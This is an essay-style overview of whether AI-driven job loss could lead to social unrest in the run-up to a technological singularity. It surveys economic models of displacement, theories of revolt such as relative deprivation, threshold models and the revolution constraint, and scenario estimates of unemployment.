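# Mass unemployment, social unrest and the approach to a technological singularity

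## The claim and the steps it depends on

A technological singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive further progress, so earlier ways of predicting events fail. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that such machines could create still more intelligent ones in less time, and that people living before the singularity can know very little about what follows it. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

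Much of the writing on the singularity deals with the event itself or its aftermath, but some deals with the years or decades beforehand, when AI takes over more and more work. The worry is that automation will make many people unemployable, that they could react irrationally, and that their reaction could make the period dangerous, whatever the machines turn out to be like.

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs to machines that do the work more cheaply. Recessions also destroy jobs, and the two causes are easy to confuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, argued in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* that automation was a poor explanation for the long-term unemployment of the Great Recession. He pointed out that automation had begun long before that unemployment, and that the slump had started in the financial system, without any sudden jump in productivity.

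An unemployable person cannot find work at a living wage whatever training they take, because machines do all such work more cheaply. (Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, uses a stricter definition of "totally unemployable" in *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI how far apart*, which is having no skills with any economic value.) As a commenter on *In defense of technological unemployment as the main AI* pointed out, someone who is worse than a machine at everything may still be employable because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at every task.

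Suppose an hour of machine time costs r dollars, and that in some task a person produces h units an hour and the machine produces m. An employer can get the person's hourly output from the machine for r × h/m dollars, so that is the most the person can earn an hour. The person will look for the task where h/m is highest. If machine time costs $2 an hour and the person is one-twentieth as fast as the machine at that task, they can earn at most 10 cents an hour, which is too little to live on even though work is available. If machine time is scarce and costs $600 an hour, the same person can earn up to $30. Wages therefore depend heavily on the price of machine time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the case where machine time is cheap, in which AI labour floods the market and wages fall below subsistence.

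A displaced worker is someone who has lost a job to automation, whether or not they later find another, so a country can have millions of displaced workers and hardly anyone unemployable. Unrest means collective action outside routine politics, from mass protest and strikes to sabotage, riot and armed revolt. Backlash is a wider term for opposition to AI through any channel, including votes, lawsuits and local planning decisions. A town council's rejection of a data centre, for example, counts as backlash but not as unrest.

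### Where the claim comes from

Early writers disagreed about whether unemployment would come before or after the singularity. The statistician I. J. Good put it after. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that very intelligent machines would design cheap robots, that the robots would put people out of work, and that the machines would then need to offer political and economic advice to make up for the trouble they had caused. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. The law professor Edward Rubin gives the same order of events in *Beneficial Precaution*, which warns that a singularity for which society has not prepared would leave a large share of the workforce with no job and no prospect of one.

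Vinge reversed the order by listing, among the symptoms of an approaching singularity, automation reaching higher and higher-level jobs until "the predictions of true technological unemployment finally come true". The claim about a dangerous run-up depends on this order. Vinge drew no conclusion about riots from it, though, and twenty years later he was fairly cheerful. Perry (2013), in *Vernor Vinge on Technological Unemployment*, reports a talk in which Vinge said he had been in "a tailspin" over the subject until about six weeks earlier, when it struck him that seven billion human-level minds working together over networks were still a remarkable resource. He thought such work could keep people employed for another fifteen or twenty years.

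By 2010 the claim had come to include unrest. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, had warned in 2009 that automation could bring economic collapse before any singularity. *Singularity Economics* (2010), a short post on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, argued that huge job losses could create the conditions for civil unrest and "a general backlash against technology" while the full change was still a generation away. In *Could income inequality lead to civil unrest in the United States*, Ford (2011) thought major social disruption looked inevitable if inequality kept growing, and expected technology to be the main cause.

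The word "irrational" has no clear origin in this literature. The Lifeboat Foundation's post, an early text that covers the full sequence from lost jobs to a revolt against technology, never describes the displaced workers as unreasonable.

Other people have made the same forecast of lost jobs without alarm. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a person in every area). One participant expected AGI to eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs, which the paper calls disruptive "but not necessarily bad". Another pictured a long and pleasant retirement for everyone.

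Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, argues in *The Economic Singularity* (2016) that most humans will become unemployable within a few decades, because machines will do anything people do for money "cheaper, faster and better". In *A Three-Part Blogpost*, he calls this a singularity in its own right, the "Economic Singularity", because he expects the effects of automating jobs to be profound enough to deserve the word. The economist Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, warns that AGI could disrupt labour markets enough to cause discontent, unrest and political instability, and so weaken democratic institutions.

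However, few people take the argument as far as revolution. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of argument and counts the speakers who make each one. Five speakers argued that AI would disrupt jobs and skills faster than institutions could adapt. Only one went on to say that capitalism would abandon the median worker, that abandoned people would lose their stake in the system, and that society would then move towards revolution, authoritarian control and socialism.

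### Five steps

Told quickly, the claim sounds like a single prediction. It needs five things to be true:

1. AI removes work faster than new work appears.
2. The losers go uncompensated.
3. Their loss turns into collective action.
4. The action is large enough to affect AI developers or governments.
5. The effect makes the transition more dangerous, and not merely slower.

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it happen, the whole chain has about a 17% chance (0.7^5). That is well below the near-certainty people sometimes express, but still high for an outcome this bad. The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, people can react to machines they only expect, which is the idea behind the "social singularity" in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026).

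Many economists reject the first step, that machines will cause lasting unemployment. They call this the Luddite fallacy, because centuries of automation have not produced it. Chace accepts that history but argues that this time machines threaten cognitive jobs. Some of the people building AI agree with him. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could take half of entry-level office jobs, with unemployment rising to between 10% and 20% within five years. Much of this disagreement is about speed. According to the AI safety FAQ *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, weavers and bank tellers could learn new skills because change came fairly slowly, but AGI might not allow workers that time.

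People who lose their work need not lose their income. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates, as one way to share the gains. It also points out that existing safety nets were designed for temporary downturns or the decline of a single industry, and seem unfit for job losses in many industries at once. Ford saw a political obstacle too. Wealthy people can use their money to gain political influence and lower taxes on wealth, so as wealth becomes more concentrated, the people who would have to pay the compensation become better able to block it.

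It is also unclear what would compensate displaced workers. Korinek notes that they lose a source of purpose along with their pay. In 1962 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, in a squib printed right after Good's chapter, suggested that being unemployed is a harder job than most and should pay more. If it paid enough, he thought, people would gladly give up half the money to have a job. The most violent version of the claim builds on this point. In it, half the workforce loses its jobs within a few years, and the government sends everyone about a thousand dollars a month. The money doesn't calm people, because they wanted their careers and the futures they had planned, and they have just heard technologists promise to merge humanity with machines. Crowds then wreck server farms and kill researchers.

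Angry people still need a way to organise, though. Ford expected unrest but admitted that the United States had "no clear organizing mechanism" for it. Private-sector unions used to do the organising but had lost most of their influence. Social media had filled that role in the Middle Eastern uprisings of 2011, and perhaps it could elsewhere.

Mass protest may also have no effect. Ordinary people have leverage over rulers and employers when those in charge need their labour, taxes or military service, and automation reduces that need. The people with the most reason to strike may already be out of work. Vinge doubted that even governments could stop the process. He thought that even if all of them understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings too great a competitive advantage.

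If unrest does slow AI development, the claim still needs a further step to show that the result is dangerous. Many people who fear AI would welcome the delay. Displaced workers could also form part of the base of a democratic movement that presses for AI to benefit everybody, much as earlier movements won ground on consumer safety, civil rights and arms control. On this view, the workers are not a hazard. The danger would have to come from something else. People may die in the unrest itself, a frightened government may turn authoritarian and stay that way, or one country may give up its lead in AI to a less careful rival. Vinge had roughly this last possibility in mind when he wrote that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

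How much mass unemployment and unrest matter depends on how long the approach to a singularity lasts. Karnofsky sees a solid chance that AI able to automate scientific research will arrive before AI that can make lower-skilled workers unemployable, since research may require less motor control and social interaction. In that case, there might be no long period of mass unemployment during which people could revolt. The AI safety FAQ acknowledges that there could be "a brutal transition and possibly social unrest" but treats the subject as secondary, because a superintelligence able to outcompete people at work might also be able to kill them.

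### Three meanings of "irrational"

People who call the unemployed irrational may have any of three faults in mind, and these can come apart.

One is being mistaken about causes. A clerk who loses a job to software and blames immigrants has made this mistake. Yudkowsky's account of the Great Recession would imply that a worker who smashes a machine in a slump that began in the banks has made it too. Ford's example is about remedies. He described supporters of the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and public spending, who relied on government pensions and health insurance but hoped the government would hit its legal limit on borrowing.

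Joining a riot can also be against a person's own interest. Rioters risk prison or death, while people who stay at home benefit equally from any concession. Models of revolt start from the puzzle of why anyone takes part.

Action can also harm the group that takes it. For example, displaced workers might burn down the data centres whose taxes fund their benefits. Even if each of them is right that they lost their job to AI, enjoys taking part and goes unpunished, they would all be poorer afterwards.

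The claim about the run-up doesn't strictly depend on any of this, because people who understand their situation perfectly and have nothing left to lose can frighten a government just as badly. The choice of meaning does affect what might help. Better information could correct a mistake about causes, but it wouldn't help someone who has correctly concluded that the new economy has no place for them.

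### Which evidence bears on which step

Economic models and employment figures help show whether AI removes work faster than new work appears. Compensation depends on policy, so the evidence on it comes from records of what governments have paid people who lost their work, and from experiments in which researchers give people jobs or cash and observe what they do.

The link from loss to collective action is the easiest to study. Historians can study the machine-breakers, and social scientists have a century of figures on unemployment, voting and violence. They also have natural experiments, in which an accident of history or policy creates similar groups to compare. Surveys are weaker evidence on this point, because people who say they would join a protest may not do so. The historical cases are limited evidence about people who are fully unemployable, because most of the displaced workers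 in them could hope to find another job eventually.

Evidence on whether action reaches developers and governments comes from past movements and from the protests, attacks and planning fights over AI in 2025 and 2026. No one has directly observed the last step, from disruption to a more dangerous transition, because no singularity has happened. That step is discussed through scenarios, and through arguments about whether a government under pressure from protesters would handle powerful AI better or worse. People's views on both depend heavily on what they already think is the main danger of AI.

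## Theories of when people who lose their work revolt

Someone who loses a job to a machine has more free time, less to lose and probably a grievance. Theorists of revolt disagree about which of these matters, and some think none matters much without an organisation to join. They mostly had peasants, factory workers and students in mind, so applying their ideas to AI takes some extrapolation.

### Less to lose, more to take

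The opportunity cost of rebellion is what a person gives up by rebelling, chiefly wages and safety. A bus driver who joins a month-long uprising loses a month's pay and probably the job. A driver who has already lost the job risks only their safety. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, apply this reasoning to whole countries and argue that the poor can threaten unrest most easily when they have little to lose, for example in a recession.

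On this view, people have less to lose by rebelling once AI eliminates their jobs. Those who are unemployable have the least to lose, because they have no future job to protect either. A worker who expects to find another job still has a reason to avoid a criminal record.

How much there is to win also matters. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models both factors in an economy with two industries, one of which uses a lot of capital per worker and the other a lot of labour. People can also leave both industries and live by "appropriation", which ranges from petty theft to guerrilla war. They keep switching until work and appropriation pay the same.

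Suppose there are K units of capital, each earning r, and L workers, each earning w. If L_A of the workers turn to appropriation, they take a fraction A(L_A) of everything the others produce. The condition that both ways of life pay the same then simplifies to:

A(L_A) / L_A = 1 / ((r/w) × K + L)

The left side falls as more people take up appropriation, because they get in one another's way. If capital's earnings rise relative to wages, the right side falls too, so more people must be living by appropriation. In one of the paper's illustrations, K and L are both 100 and A(L_A) = L_A/(150 + L_A), which gives L_A = 100 × (r/w) − 50. When a unit of capital earns 0.6 times the wage, 10 of the 100 workers live by appropriation, and they get about 6% of output. At 0.9 times the wage, 40 do, and they get about 21%.

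A recession tends to reduce both wages and wealth. Lower wages make looting more attractive, but lower wealth leaves less to loot, so the two effects partly cancel. When automation lowers wages while raising profits, both changes encourage conflict. Technology can do this without being labour-saving in the usual sense. Progress in the capital-heavy industry makes that industry grow and the labour-heavy one shrink, which releases more workers than the growing industry can absorb at the old wage. In another of the paper's illustrations, so many people turn to looting that even the owners of capital end up poorer. As real-world evidence, Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite a study of Colombia in which conflict increased when the price of labour-intensive coffee fell and when the price of capital-intensive oil rose.

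In the model, subsidising wages reduces conflict because people get the subsidy only if they work. A lump sum doesn't reduce it, because people keep the money whether they work or loot. This suggests that a monthly cheque wouldn't calm displaced workers, but a wage subsidy can't help someone whom nobody will hire. The model also covers only people who fight or steal for gain. It leaves out marches and strikes for better benefits, which a cheque might do more to prevent.

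### Disappointed expectations

In his 1970 book *Why Men Rebel*, the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr attributed rebellion to relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they get. If only opportunity cost mattered, the poorest people would be the most likely to rebel. Under Gurr's theory, if a cleaner and a former accountant each live on $15,000 a year, but the cleaner never expected more and the accountant expected $90,000, the accountant would be much angrier.

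If people revolt when their lives fall short of what they expected, then in the run-up to a singularity, professionals with long training and definite plans are more likely to revolt than casual workers, who expected less. If technology companies tell everyone to expect abundance, the gap between what people expect and what they have can widen even for those whose incomes haven't changed.

Gurr thought that revolt depended not only on anger but also on whether people believe that political action is justified and useful, and whether they are organised well enough to act against the government's power to repress them or channel their anger elsewhere. Forty years later, in *Why Men Rebel Redux* (2011), he put more weight on group identity. He noted that the people who protest against globalisation are mainly young and live in rich countries that gain from it, while the poor of the global South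 mostly don't protest. A translator, a lorry driver and a paralegal may all lose their work to the same technology without thinking of themselves as one group.

The sociologist James Davies proposed a related idea in 1962, that revolutions come when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal, and people's expectations keep rising while their circumstances get worse. The theory is called the "J-curve" because a graph of those circumstances looks like an upside-down letter J.

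*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on why capitalism has outlived so many predictions of its end, tries to derive the J-curve from the psychology of loss. People judge their income against a reference point, roughly what they are used to. They feel a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as a gain of the same size, which normally makes them reluctant to risk what they have. But each further loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has just lost most of a salary has less to fear from another loss, so a dangerous gamble can start to look worthwhile.

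This mood doesn't last, because the reference point moves. Suppose people close a fraction γ of the gap each year by getting used to their new income. After a sudden permanent fall of size Δ, the gap after k years is (1 − γ)^k × Δ. If revolt is attractive only while the gap exceeds some threshold ε, the window closes after

k* = ln(Δ/ε) / ln(1/(1 − γ))

years. Studies of happiness suggest that people get halfway used to a change in income in 1.4 to 3.1 years. For a shock eight times the threshold, the gap must halve three times, so the window stays open for about four to nine years. Ova admits that it is an assumption, though a defensible one, that people get used to being poor at the same speed as they lose the will to revolt.

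Ova's further conclusion, that slow declines never open a window however large they become in total, doesn't follow from the equation. If income falls by s every year, the gap between people's income and what they are used to settles at s/γ. With γ = 0.3 and a fall of 3 percentage points a year, people end up about 10 points below what they are used to and stay there for as long as the fall continues. Whether that is enough to open a window depends on ε, which nobody has measured. If it is, losses from AI could continue year after year and keep the window open, much as Ova thinks mounting war losses did in Russia between 1914 and 1917.

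In Ova's derivation, income is flat before the fall, so the long improvement that gave the J-curve its shape plays no part in the result. This fits the historical data. Knutsen (2014), in *Income Growth and Revolutions*, analysed 150 countries between 1919 and 2003 and found that revolutions were more frequent after J-curves, but largely because a J-curve ends in an economic crisis. Low short-term growth raised the chance of both attempted and successful revolutions. However, AI might put people out of work during a boom, and national growth figures can't show what happens when workers are in a crisis but the country isn't.

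### Organisations and leaders

In the 1970s, sociologists of the resource mobilisation school started from the observation that many people are angry but few revolt. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald criticised earlier work for assuming that movements grow and shrink with people's grievances. They argued that there is nearly always enough discontent to supply a movement, but that money, leaders, meeting places and the backing of established groups are scarce. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, kept discontent as one factor among several but considered group organisation the main determinant of whether people can mobilise. Gurr came to accept much of this. He wrote that most studies confirm that the immediate source of political action is whether and how people are organised, though he still thought their grievances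 shaped the process.

If this is right, the unemployment rate predicts unrest poorly. People who lose their jobs also lose the workplace where they met and perhaps the union that represented them, a weakness Martin Ford saw in the United States. The people most likely to protest may be those who still have jobs but expect to lose them, because they have colleagues, an employer to bargain with and work they can withhold. Unrest would tend to come early in the run-up to a singularity, while unions still have members, rather than when unemployment is highest.

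Peter Turchin, who studies cycles of political instability, thinks the leaders of a revolt will be "counter-elites", ambitious people shut out of the establishment. He compares workers with horses, which did not rebel when engines took over their work. The United States had 21 million horses and similar animals in 1900 and 3 million in 1960. Humans have more social power than horses, but in his view ordinary workers still need counter-elites to organise their anger against the government. Without such leaders, he thinks, they can do little more than vote for populists.

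Turchin uses the term "elite overproduction" for when more people expect high positions than a society can offer. He thinks AI will make this worse because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to challenge those in power. He worries most about lawyers, because Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Lawyers' starting salaries have split into two clusters, one near $190,000 and a larger one near $60,000, and many in the lower cluster owe $160,000 or more for law school. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and predicts a large destabilising shock within about a decade.

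The number of lawyers per person had nearly tripled by 2010 and no revolution had followed, so a surplus of lawyers can't be sufficient to cause one. A commenter on Turchin's essay objected that the United States has no great mass of angry young people and no revolutionary story about a better future. Turchin agreed that the last youth bulge had peaked in the late 2010s, but he didn't think a youth bulge was the most important cause of instability. The lack of a story looks like the more serious problem for his theory, because it isn't obvious what redundant lawyers could promise their followers that would compare with Lenin's promise that workers would run the factories.

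Even so, Turchin's theory suggests that AI would lead to scattered discontent and populist votes if it took warehouse and driving jobs first, but to more organized opposition if it took professional jobs first. Professionals already know how to draft a manifesto, raise money and sue.

### When revolt would pay the poor

A government that sees unrest coming can pay people to stay calm. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a well-known model of this bargain, which Acemoglu sets out in his Massachusetts Institute of Technology lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026). In the model, a rich elite governs, and the poor have no vote but could overthrow it. The revolution constraint is the condition under which the poor gain more from revolting than from accepting the existing order.

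Let ȳ be average income. The rich are a fraction δ of the population and receive a share θ of all income, so the poor divide the remaining 1 − θ among themselves and each gets (1 − θ)ȳ/(1 − δ). In the simplest version a revolution always succeeds. It destroys a fraction μ of the economy for good and leaves the poor to divide everything that survives, which gives each of them (1 − μ)ȳ/(1 − δ). Revolt pays if

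(1 − μ)ȳ/(1 − δ) > (1 − θ)ȳ/(1 − δ)

and, since ȳ/(1 − δ) cancels, this is the same as θ > μ. The poor gain from revolution if the rich take a larger share of income than the revolution would destroy.

Suppose a revolution would destroy half the economy (μ = 0.5). If the rich receive 40% of income, the poor have 60% in peacetime and would have only 50% of the old total after a revolution, so they would lose by revolting. If automation raises the share of the rich to 70%, the poor have 30% in peacetime and could get 50% by revolting. The rich can remove the incentive by handing over 20% of national income, which brings the poor up to the 50% they could get by revolting.

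Real revolutions often fail. If this one succeeds with probability 0.5 and failed rebels get nothing, the poor can expect 0.5 × 50% = 25% from revolt. That is less than the 30% they already have, so they no longer gain by revolting, even without a transfer. In general, they gain if p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ, where p is the probability of success.

| Share of the rich (θ) | Transfer to the poor | Chance of success (p) | The poor have in peace | The poor expect from revolt | Does revolt pay? |
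|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | 1 | 60% | 50% | No |
| 70% | none | 1 | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| 70% | 20% | 1 | 50% | 50% | No |
| 70% | none | 0.5 | 30% | 25% | No |
| 95% | none | 0.5 | 5% | 25% | Yes |

The last row is closest to a singularity. As machines take over work and their owners collect most of the income, the poor have so little to lose that even a revolt that will probably fail can be worth attempting. With 5% of income in peacetime, they would gain on average from any revolt with more than a 10% chance of success. Full automation might also remove the leverage that gives them a chance. These are averages, though, and ending up with "nothing" can mean death, so a cautious person would want much better odds. An economy that runs on data centres and power lines may also be easy to wreck, which would raise μ and deter anyone who hoped to take it over intact.

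### Why promises fail, and why revolts are rare

In the example, the rich prevent a revolution by paying the poor 20% of national income, but this works only if the poor believe the payments will continue. In Acemoglu's full model they often don't, because the poor can act together in any given year only with probability q. In years when they can't, a revolution would be hopeless, so the elite pays nothing.

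Suppose q is 0.1 and people value next year's money at 90% of this year's. In a dangerous year, the poor can count on transfers now and in about one future year out of ten. To them, this is worth only 19% as much as the same transfer made every year. (The formula is 1 − β(1 − q), with β = 0.9.) To make up for the missing years, the elite would have to hand over 0.2/0.19 of national income in each dangerous year, or about 105%. This is impossible, so there is a revolution that both sides would have preferred to avoid. If the poor could organise in about half of all years, the figure would be about 36%, which the elite can afford.

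So people who can seldom organise are harder to buy off than people who can organise often. If displaced workers are as scattered as resource mobilisation theory suggests, they will rarely be a threat, but when they are, they will have little reason to believe the government's offers. Acemoglu also considers an elite that keeps its promises in quiet years because it fears punishment later. Such an elite can credibly promise more, up to a limit.

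In the model, giving the poor the vote averts revolution because it replaces their temporary power to riot with a permanent power to tax. Displaced workers in a democracy already have the vote, so the model gives more reason to expect ordinary politics than revolution there, provided that votes decide who pays tax and who receives benefits.

Ova extends the commitment argument to the welfare state. The J-curve window closes as people get used to their losses, so a government that makes promises while it is open has a strong incentive to break them afterwards. Constitutional social rights and benefits that rise automatically in a slump make the promises harder to break. Governments also seem to have considerable room to redistribute. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has it all, inequality before taxes and transfers in 2019 was nearly the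 same in the United States (0.505), Britain (0.508) and Finland (0.512). Taxes and transfers reduced it to 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273 respectively.

The paper therefore explains the rarity of revolts by arguing that an elite that understands the revolution constraint will redistribute just enough to satisfy it. No revolution occurs, but the threat of one determines the level of benefits. If so, decades of calm are poor evidence that displaced workers are harmless, because government benefits may have kept them from revolting.

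Ova concedes that if the elite always pays the right amount, revolutions never happen, so the model can't explain the ones that do. Ova suggests making the elite unsure how angry people are or how fast they will adapt, so that it sometimes pays too little, but leaves that model to future work. The paper instead looks at cases where a government can't pay, perhaps because it has defaulted on its debts or an outside lender forbids new spending. It classes Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024 this way, and mass uprisings brought down both governments. Lebanon in 2020 was in the same position, but its regime survived. This evidence is suggestive at best, since there are only a handful of cases and Ova classified them after the event.

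It does suggest that AI could be most dangerous politically in countries whose workers lose their jobs to machines owned abroad. Their governments may have no money to support the unemployed, whereas a country that owns the machines can tax them.

### Why anyone joins

A large hole in this argument is that the poor don't act as a single person. Apolte (2010) argues in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?* that θ > μ is only the condition under which the poor would gain from revolt as a group. An individual still has no reason to take part, because people who stay at home gain just as much. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

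In the example with θ = 0.7 and μ = 0.5, someone who lives on $12,000 a year would have $20,000 after a successful revolution. If joining raises the chance of success by one in a million, it raises that person's expected income by 0.8 cents a year but carries a real risk of prison or death. With these numbers, nobody joins, however unequal the country is.

Rebels could avoid the problem by keeping the spoils for themselves. With θ = 0.7 and μ = 0.5, the income that survives from the rich is 35% of the old national income. If 5% of the population carries out the revolution and divides that money, each participant gets seven times the average income. If the revolution needs 70% of the population, each gets half the average, which may not be enough to justify the risk. The private rewards are therefore greatest when a small group can carry out the revolution, and its members needn't be poor.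 Apolte mentions Castro, Lenin and Trotsky as revolutionaries who were never poor, and concludes that inequality is neither sufficient nor necessary for a revolution. His argument fits Turchin's frustrated lawyers better than a mass uprising of the unemployed.

Large crowds do riot, however, and most rioters get no share of a national income. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The threshold combines everything the person cares about, including anger, excitement, loot and fear of arrest. Fear matters less as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one participant.

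Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

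If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the same window breaks, but nobody in the square will be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter points out that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone lunatic among respectable citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

### Whether rioters are irrational

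Granovetter assumes, but does not show, that rioters are rational, in the sense that they act on their own goals given what they see around them. He does show that nobody can infer from a riot's size or destructiveness that the rioters are irrational. The last person to join, who does so only after 99 others have, may hate disorder and would have gone home quietly if the second rioter hadn't broken a window.

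The free-rider problem makes joining a revolt against a person's own interest only if that person cares about nothing except their share of the eventual gains. Someone who enjoys the fight, wants to stand by friends or wants to loot has a reason to join that doesn't depend on the revolution succeeding. A person can also value justice enough to accept a financial loss.

An outcome can be irrational even when each person's choice is sensible. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, each looter chooses sensibly because looting pays as well as working, but everyone, including the looters, ends up poorer than if nobody had looted. Free-riding can produce the opposite failure, in which everyone sensibly stays at home and puts up with a government they could have removed together.

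None of these models deals with people who are wrong about why they lost their jobs. They take beliefs and preferences as given, so a worker who blames the wrong culprit can still count as rational. Anyone who says the unemployed will react irrationally needs separate evidence of such mistakes. Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* treated political violence as starting in a non-rational reaction to frustration, but in 2011 he called it a mistake to suggest that people who respond violently to injustice are non-rational. He recommended looking at what they want and whether their actions help them get it.

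### Why the timing is hard to predict

Granovetter's riot example also shows why average anger is a bad guide to when trouble will start. If F(r) is the proportion of people with thresholds of r or less, and r(t) is the proportion already rioting, the proportion rioting at the next step is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, and that point depends on the whole spread of thresholds, especially those of the few people who would act early.

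"Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (Granovetter, 1978) considers a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number who riot jumps from about six to nearly 100, even though the average stays the same. No opinion poll on AI and jobs could detect such a small difference in the spread of thresholds.

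Whether a crowd riots also depends on who happens to turn up. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that about 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will contain one starter and nobody willing to follow. About half of the crowds will therefore have at most one rioter, while another crowd from the same city might riot in large numbers.

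People also need to know what others know. Ova uses a branch of game theory in which each person has only a private, imprecise idea of the government's strength, and finds that people attack only if the government is very weak. An event that everyone sees, and knows everyone else has seen, can make a revolt possible again. City squares and national broadcasts used to provide such events. Ova suspects that personalised news feeds don't, but acknowledges studies which found that social media increased protest in Russia and mobile phones increased it in Africa.

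How AI removes jobs could therefore matter as much as how many it removes. If firms stop hiring, millions of people may each conclude that they were unlucky. But if a large employer dismisses 30,000 people in a day and names AI as the reason, everyone learns of it at the same time.

All this makes it very hard to predict which town will riot or when, but it is easier to predict whether there will be a riot somewhere in the country. If each angry gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, the chance of at least one large riot is about 65% with ten independent gatherings and over 99% with fifty. Mass unemployment could therefore make riots more likely just by increasing the number of gatherings, even if it didn't change anyone's threshold.

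## Economic models of how much work could disappear, and how fast

Economists usually study automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. In the best-known version of this model, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, software that enters invoices displaces the bookkeeper from that task. Demand for bookkeepers can still recover, because cheaper bookkeeping attracts more clients, who also need the tasks that only a person can do. Through what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, automation may also create new tasks, such as checking the software's work for errors. The outlook for workers is worst with what they call "so-so" technologies, which replace people without making anything much cheaper.

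Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates as a benchmark for AI. The claim that the run-up to a singularity would be dangerous starts with AI removing work faster than new work appears. Taken literally, that step describes what machines already did from 1987 to 2017 without causing lasting mass unemployment. Whether AI would cause it depends a lot on how fast it removes work.

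### Speed of displacement and length of search

If the same share of workers loses jobs to AI every year, the extra unemployment eventually settles at

share displaced per year × average years spent searching

| Workers displaced each year | Average search of six months | Average search of two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% unemployed | 2% unemployed |
| 5% | 2.5% unemployed | 10% unemployed |

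These figures are in addition to ordinary unemployment, which follows the same rule. In normal times in Korinek and colleagues' model, about 0.9% of employed Americans become unemployed each month and about 23% of the unemployed find work each month, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.8%.

The worst case in the table takes time to develop. If the chance of finding a job stays constant, extra unemployment reaches about 4% after one year and nearly 9% after four. If displaced workers are unemployable, unemployment never levels off, so losing 5% of the original workforce each year would leave 25% out of work after five years.

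Many workers can also lose their jobs while the unemployment rate stays low. If 5% of workers are displaced each year and each takes six months to find a new job, only 2.5% are out of work at any time, but over ten years the job losses add up to the equivalent of half the workforce. Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers who found new jobs took pay cuts of 10% to 20%.

Faster displacement probably also makes the search for a new job longer, since more people are applying for the same vacancies. Korinek and colleagues, writing for a research institute at Anthropic, include this effect in three scenarios for the United States in 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. In these scenarios, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers.

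| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

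Even in the extreme scenario, most of the labor force still has work. Office workers face something like a very bad recession, while electricians enjoy a boom because robots can't yet do their work in the model. If Peter Turchin is right that frustrated professionals lead revolts, 11.9% unemployment concentrated among office workers could be more dangerous than the same rate spread evenly across occupations.

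### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might keep laying people off until they run out of customers, even though they sell to people who earn wages. Each firm gets the full saving from replacing its own workers, but most of the spending those workers cut back would have gone to its rivals.

Suppose ten identical firms pay each worker $50,000 a year, and AI can do the same job for $15,000, saving $35,000. A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the ten firms' products. Each layoff therefore costs the ten firms $17,500 in sales. The firm that lays the worker off bears only a tenth of that loss, $1,750, so it gains $33,250, while the ten firms together gain only $17,500.

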